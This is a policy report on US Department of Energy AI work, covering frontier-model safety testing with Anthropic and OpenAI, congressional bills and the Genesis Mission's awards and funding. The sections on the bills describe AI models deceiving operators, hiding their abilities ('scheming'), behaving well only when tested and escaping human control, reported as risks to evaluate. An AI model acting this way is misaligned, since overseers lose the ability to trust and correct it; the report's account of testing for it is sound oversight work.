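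Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. When the Middle East was in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier worked well on real conversations but gave no error rates for them.

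Anthropic planned to share the method with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The NNSA contributed under its own nuclear security mission, and neither the red-teaming nor the classifier was part of FASST.

### OpenAI and the laboratories

In July 2024, OpenAI announced its first large project with a national laboratory, a biological safety evaluation with Los Alamos. Earlier evaluations had mostly used written questions, but someone who knows a procedure on paper may still fail to carry it out in a laboratory. OpenAI and Los Alamos planned to have experienced scientists and novices perform standard tasks, such as growing cells, while OpenAI's GPT-4o model helped them by voice and camera. The researchers would measure how much the model helped each group. The announcement did not include results. OpenAI linked the project to Executive Order 14110, not to FASST.

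By early 2025 the laboratories were also using the companies' models in their own research. In January, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with Nvidia chips, for researchers at all three NNSA weapons laboratories to share. The agreement also covered work on nuclear security, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would advise on safety.

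On 28 February 2025, more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories took part in an "AI Jam Session" with OpenAI and Anthropic. The scientists tried the companies' models on problems from their own fields and gave feedback on the answers. This tested the models' usefulness more than their safety. One day of trials could show which tasks were worth pursuing, but not whether the models would speed up research over months.

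The laboratories arranged this work with the companies separately from FASST, but it weakened one argument for FASST, because DOE's weapons scientists were getting a general reasoning model without paying to train one. They would still need the specialised scientific models that Fu had described.

### Two plans in Congress

The Senate's Department of Energy AI Act would have made safety testing part of FASST by law. Its "AI risk program" directed DOE to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI systems, in consultation with the defence, intelligence, homeland security and commerce authorities. DOE would also have drawn up a classification of risks. The first version of the bill from U.S. Congress listed seven abilities to include:

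- producing information at a given level of classification
- helping to produce nuclear weapons information
- helping to create chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats, including threats to infrastructure and energy
- helping to write malware that threatens national security
- undermining public trust in AI or in national security
- deceiving a human operator or computer system, or acting against the operator's goals
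- acting autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions

The November 2024 substitute expanded the list to include vulnerability to data theft by hackers and any other "emerging or unforeseen risk" that the secretary identified. This last item, the ninth, was so broad that the number of items on the list hardly mattered.

The items on deception and autonomy would have taken DOE well beyond its usual expertise. A weapons designer can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is right, but nobody has an equivalent way to check for deception, because a model that deceives its operator may also behave well when it recognises a test. The bill directed DOE to research alignment, which it defined as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions, but did not say how to test for it. The bill did not pass, so the risk programme never became law.

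In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a much stronger measure, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give DOE 90 days to open a testing programme that developers of the largest models would have to join. The bill has no connection with FASST.

| | S. 4664 risk programme (2024) | Hawley-Blumenthal programme (2025) |
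|---|---|---|
| Part of FASST | Yes | No |
| Models covered | No size threshold | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Must companies take part? | No | Yes |
| What companies must provide | Nothing specified | On request, code, training data, model weights and other details |
| Penalty | None | At least $1 million a day |
| Report on future regulation | None in the risk programme | Within 360 days, then yearly updates |

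DOE would test models for weapons risks, loss of control and "scheming". The bill defines scheming as a model deceiving its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its abilities. DOE would also study whether AI might escape human control, and give Congress options that could include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill would ban companies from releasing a covered model unless they took part in the testing programme and supplied what DOE requested. The model would not have to pass, so a developer could release it even after an alarming report. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) still calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of its penalties, and predicts that such a programme would grow into active regulation. That is plausible, since DOE would have to recommend permanent rules within a year.

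According to the same review, the bill provides no new money, so DOE would have to use existing budgets to test the 30 or so models that Epoch AI expected to exceed the threshold. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Hawley still wanted Congress to pass the bill. The bill will expire in January 2027 if Congress does not pass it.

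### From the Action Plan to the 2026 order

The Trump administration kept testing voluntary and put Commerce in charge of it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that Commerce's CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with the companies and with agencies expert in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats. This allowed for the NNSA's work but did not give DOE the lead. The plan also listed DOE among the agencies that should recruit leading AI researchers, but it did not revive FASST.

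In May 2026 CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST says the agreements allow testing in classified environments and evaluators from across the government may take part, so DOE's specialists can join.

President Trump's 2 June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity set up a separate review. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, in consultation with NIST and several White House officials. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to selected "trusted partners". The order bars the use of these provisions to create a compulsory licence. The White House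 introduced the framework in August, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The order does not name DOE, so the department could take part only under a general phrase about coordinating with "other agencies, as appropriate". Omitting DOE makes sense for a review of hacking, the NSA's speciality, but it means that testing models for nuclear risks still depends on older, weaker arrangements.

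The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House proposal from the same month by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would also build on CAISI by establishing it in law. The commerce secretary would have to consult the energy secretary in doing so. The bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). CAISI's duties would include studying safeguards against the use of AI for nuclear weapons, and it would still need DOE's help with that work.

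### Can a partner be a fair judge?

DOE has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Los Alamos planned to evaluate OpenAI's models for biological risks and, six months later, agreed to run one of them on its own supercomputer. S. 4664 would have mixed the roles further by having one programme build models, seek company partners and assess risks. Testing is voluntary, so a company that dislikes a harsh finding can stop supplying models. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether DOE was lenient with a partner.

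DOE's defenders can reply that it does not decide whether a company may release a model, so it cannot offer approval in exchange for favours. Commerce, not DOE, leads the negotiations over access. The NNSA also has a strong reason to find leaks, because preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is its job. Cooperation also produces better tests. The NNSA spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, which it could hardly have done with an unwilling company.

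The reply is convincing for nuclear knowledge, where specialists can check an answer against known facts and no other agency could replace them. It is less convincing for biology or deception, where evaluators must judge how much help is too much or what counts as deceptive. Ties to a company could influence those judgments even if everyone acts in good faith.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a similar problem with the June order, under which the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. A government agency may also be biased against a company. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk by June 2026. Anthropic was then challenging that decision in court.

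The federation wants independent, government-funded research centres to check the evaluations. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers' money. The federation accepts that this would take extra time and resources. Most national laboratories have the same legal status as these centres, but the federation's examples, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, come from outside DOE. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill similarly provides for classified third-party assessments and blind evaluations where feasible. For nuclear tests, which need DOE's own specialists, the department could have a laboratory with no ties to the company re-mark a sample of the answers without knowing which model produced them.

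## The Genesis Mission, which took FASST's place

When President Trump took office in January 2025, the FASST bills had just expired and the initiative had no budget of its own. Parts of the plan soon reappeared in the new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for "world-class scientific datasets", much like FASST's first pillar, and for automated laboratories. The Genesis Mission followed four months later. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) describes it as a significant expansion of the Action Plan's proposal on data.

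DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies led FASST, whereas Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs Genesis. In late 2025 the department also created an Office of AI and Quantum, separate from the Office of Science, according to AIP.

### Executive Order 14363

Trump launched Genesis by signing Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. DOE's stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years. The order directs DOE to build the American Science and Security Platform, which would connect the laboratories' supercomputers, cloud services and federal scientific data. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific foundation models. They would also create AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to test hypotheses and automate research. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office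 of Science and Technology Policy, coordinates the other agencies.

Unlike the FASST fact sheet, the order set deadlines. McKenzie and Scientific American report these:

- 60 days (23 January 2026): identify at least 20 scientific and technological challenges
- 90 days (22 February): list the available computing, storage and networking resources, including those of companies
- 120 days (24 March): choose the first datasets and plan how to add them to the platform
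- 240 days (22 July): review the laboratories' capacity for experiments and manufacturing directed by AI
- 270 days (21 August): show that the platform can make progress on at least one challenge

DOE published 26 challenges on 12 February, about three weeks after the first deadline.

Most of the early tasks involved making lists and plans, because the order came with no money. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, point out that an executive order can assign responsibilities but cannot create funding or legal authority. Lockwood, the supercomputing specialist who tracked FASST, noted that the order directed DOE to identify computers but not to buy them.

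The main goal is also hard to check. At a House hearing in December 2025, Gil named four ways to judge Genesis: its computing capacity, the size and readiness of its datasets, the problem-solving ability of its models, and whether scientists adopt them. This is more than DOE ever offered for FASST. But none of these criteria tracks scientific productivity, so DOE could do well on all four without showing that it had doubled that productivity.

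### What Genesis kept, added and dropped

| FASST pillar | Genesis counterpart | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ready data, mostly DOE's own | Secure access to federal, open, company-owned and computer-generated data | Many more agencies contribute |
| New energy-efficient AI supercomputers, developed with chip companies | Laboratory supercomputers, secure cloud services and companies' computers | More reliance on companies' machines |
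| "Safe, secure and trustworthy" models | Scientific foundation models and AI agents | Agents added; safety less prominent |
| Applications in science, energy and security, with robotic laboratories | A list of national challenges, with robotic laboratories | More specific, and now includes other agencies' problems |

Genesis kept FASST's core cycle, in which models propose experiments, robots carry them out, and the results improve the models. It also kept the emphasis on preparing data. Gil told the House committee that DOE would have to curate datasets "discipline by discipline and field by field", and that data was "the heart of the equation". Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge had told senators much the same about FASST a year earlier.

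The Genesis Mission's largest addition to FASST is the involvement of other agencies. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs will combine health records and genetic data with DOE's supercomputers to detect disease earlier. NASA will help analyze more than 150 petabytes (150 million gigabytes) of space data. The NNSA and the Defense Department will use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapon components, including nuclear ones. Divyansh Kaushik had warned that training a FASST model on classified data would give thieves a single target, and connecting data from many agencies on one platform makes this problem bigger.

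Quantum computing has also become much more prominent. Gil's targets include an error-correcting quantum computer by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Senate's FASST bill had asked for 500 new researchers, but they would have been DOE employees rather than trainees across the country.

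Model safety is no longer a main goal. DOE describes the mission's three priorities as energy dominance, discovery science and national security. FASST was also meant to teach the government how large AI systems behave, which could help it govern them. None of the three priorities covers this. The challenges in the White House's July announcement also do not include testing AI for dangerous abilities. DOE's *The Genesis Mission Platform* page uses "trustworthy" to describe the scientific output, not the models.

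The government still tests frontier models through CAISI and the NNSA. But DOE has more reason to make safety a goal of Genesis than it had with FASST, because an agent that runs experiments can cause damage that a model answering questions cannot. The closest thing to a safety goal in DOE's plans for company partnerships is a working group on "AI model development and validation".

Clean energy has partly survived. Nuclear fission and fusion, which produce little carbon, are the only energy sources on the order's list of priority fields. DOE has since funded a Genesis project on geothermal energy too, but it presents this work as a route to affordable and reliable power. Climate research has fared worse. According to AIP, DOE's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut Earth and environmental modelling by 76% and direct the remaining money towards AI and Genesis. It would also close the Atmospheric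 Radiation Measurement facility, a strange choice given that DOE calls data the heart of its AI programme.

DOE's announcements trace Genesis to Trump's own orders. For example, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), which announced a partnership body for the mission, says the department is building on two of those orders and does not mention FASST. The case for calling Genesis a successor to FASST rests on their similar plans and on some of the mission's projects, which DOE had started before Genesis existed.

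### The first awards

DOE announced $320 million in awards in December 2025, two weeks after the order. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Argonne received $30 million to lead a consortium on self-improving scientific models. Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will distribute models and data to researchers. DOE had first invited applications for some of the awards in 2024, under President Biden. According to Lockwood, the package also included $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running DOE programme in scientific computing, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment. He concluded that DOE had "recolored" existing money as Genesis funding.

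In March 2026 DOE offered another $293 million for teams to work on the 26 challenges. Phase I projects would last six to nine months and receive less than $1 million each, enough to try out an idea. Phase II projects would last several years and receive about $5 million each. According to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said DOE received more than 5,000 proposals, two and a half times as many as for its next largest call.

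DOE selected 278 of them in July, or about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to make nuclear facilities faster and cheaper to build and run, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

In October DOE added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million and six Phase I projects. They include a digital copy of SPARC, a fusion machine that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is developing, and a shared system for running particle accelerators automatically. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297, one more than the sum of the two announcements.

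It is too early to judge most of this work. Even the shortest projects DOE selected in July will not finish before about January 2027.

An older project at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York offers some early evidence on whether scientific models can improve as language models did. Researchers there built a foundation model for nuclear and particle physics with 300 petabytes of data from the laboratory's ion collider. Gil said their results showed the scaling laws he was looking for, meaning the model improved predictably as it grew and trained on more data (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*).

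That is encouraging for particle physics, where one machine produces enormous amounts of data in a consistent form. It is weaker evidence for fields such as battery chemistry, where records are small and scattered. Gil himself said that some problems lack suitable data or need better AI methods than exist today. Brookhaven's collider also finished its last run that month, so the model has lost its main source of new data.

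### Companies and computers

Genesis depends on companies much more than FASST, which was to involve them mainly as hardware suppliers and research partners. Twenty-four companies signed initial agreements with DOE in December 2025, and in February the department launched the Genesis Mission Consortium to coordinate partnerships. Teams applying for the larger awards had to include a company. As a result, more companies (157) than universities (142) are taking part in the July projects.

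In July the Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in commitments from consortium members. Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026) reported that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The $800 million and $2.4 billion totals must overlap, because all industry commitments still totaled only $2.5 billion in late November.

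Most of this is access to the companies' own chips and models, and little is cash that DOE could spend as it liked. A credit worth $1 million at list price may cost the company much less to provide. The companies also gain, since researchers who build their methods around one supplier's models may keep paying for them after the credits run out. But the offer is hard for DOE to refuse. Gil said in February that the laboratories didn't have enough computing capacity for Genesis and called the gap "massive".

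DOE has attached the Genesis name to three new supercomputers, which Lockwood's notes describe as planned:

| Computer | Laboratory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | About 10,000 AMD MI355X accelerators |
| Equinox | Argonne | About 10,000 Nvidia B200-type accelerators |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia B200-type accelerators |

Lux and Solstice use Oracle's cloud infrastructure. Lockwood calls Lux and Equinox "modest". Each would have about a quarter as many accelerators as Frontier, although their chips are newer and better suited to AI.

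DOE's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes money for supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge but none for the American Science Cloud, according to APS News (2026). DOE has called the cloud the "cornerstone" of the platform's infrastructure, so an important part of Genesis has no clear source of money.

### What Congress has paid for

Congress had provided some money for this kind of work before Genesis existed. The budget law that Trump signed in July 2025 gave DOE $150 million to develop self-improving AI models for science, mainly by cleaning and preparing data. It gave the NNSA another $115 million to speed up its work with AI. Representative Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, said the law had helped pay for some of the December awards.

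Those awards alone are worth more than the $265 million total. Most of the money for the December awards and the March call came from DOE's regular appropriations or from funds the laboratories set aside for their own research, according to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*.

For fiscal 2027, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum. Both chambers rejected the proposal, as Wilkinson reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). In November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would allow up to about $467.8 million, or 39% of the request, for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices. Congress has not passed a final bill, so DOE is operating at fiscal 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

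The senators' figure is less than a fifth of the $2.4 billion a year in the original FASST bill. However, it is in an appropriations bill, whereas the FASST figure was only a ceiling on funding.

### How much of the $5 billion is new?

On 22 July 2026 the White House announced "more than $5 billion" in federal commitments to Genesis from over 15 agencies. It did not break down the sum, but several agencies published their own figures.

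| Agency | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Over $1.5 billion | Over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion planned for 2027 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Over $1.2 billion | Fiscal 2026 money already committed and planned 2027 spending |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Up to $583 million | $400 million over four years for automated laboratories, $83 million for data infrastructure and up to $100 million for datasets |
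| Department of the Interior | About $110 million | Data and research in fiscal 2025 and 2026 |

The defence and NSF figures come from Skinner (2026), and the others from NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026) and the Department of the Interior's *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* (2026). These figures total about $3.4 billion. The remaining $1.6 billion presumably includes DOE's own awards. Other agencies, such as NASA and the Department of Agriculture, described their contributions mainly as data and expertise.

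Very little of the $3.4 billion appears to be new. NIH says its sum is funding "aligned to" the Genesis challenges, which can include research it would have paid for anyway. Interior's figure includes money from fiscal 2025, which ended before Trump signed the order. The largest item, the Defense Department's $1.3 billion, was planned for 2027, and Congress had not yet passed that year's budget.

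UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026), a briefing for universities and companies that do research together, says that Congress had appropriated only an original $300 million for Genesis. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

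The $5 billion therefore counts existing and planned research that the administration has brought under the Genesis name. It does not mean that American science has $5 billion more to spend. Grouping the research could still be useful if it gets agencies to share data and computers.

### The cost to other research

If Genesis has little new money, its funding may have to come from other research. Lockwood believes that DOE took the $293 million for the March call from its research programmes' budgets, then invited those programmes to compete for it. Physicists told ScienceInsider that they expected their fields to shrink to help pay for Genesis. One long-time observer of DOE told Cho, "We can't abandon the rest of science." Cho reported fears that the $8.2 billion Office of Science would be left with whatever the new offices did not want.

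Representative Deborah Ross of North Carolina, a Democrat on the House Science Committee, was enthusiastic about Genesis but pointed out that the administration had proposed a 7% cut to the Office of Science for fiscal 2026, cancelled billions of dollars in grants and dismissed scientists. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Ramzanali, a former White House science official, said the $293 million was welcome but that the administration also wanted to cut NSF by 55%. That would reduce NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, a loss more than 16 times the size of the DOE call. The cut is only a proposal, and Congress kept NSF at about $8.8 billion in fiscal 2026.

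Gil told Congress in December 2025 that DOE's new offices would complement basic research and that past investment in science had made them possible. In Zhang's interview *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (November 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. He has also said that Genesis needs more money, telling Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding".

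IFP also traces most of the money to existing budgets, which supports the critics' account of where it came from. Whether this counts as diversion depends partly on who gets the money back. Some has gone to fields whose researchers feared losing it. The October awards, for example, include a particle physics project at MIT and the accelerator project at Lawrence Berkeley. Physicists who want to use AI may lose nothing, but those whose work has no use for it have fewer places to apply unless Congress increases total funding.

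### Attempts to put Genesis into law

Gil told Axios in June 2026 that for Genesis to last, Congress needed to provide more money for research and pass a bipartisan law establishing the programme. He calls it a "decade-long endeavor", but it still depends on an executive order, which a later president could revoke as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

A House bill, the GENESIS Act (H.R. 6360), would give the programme a basis in law. Like the earlier FASST bills, it will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.
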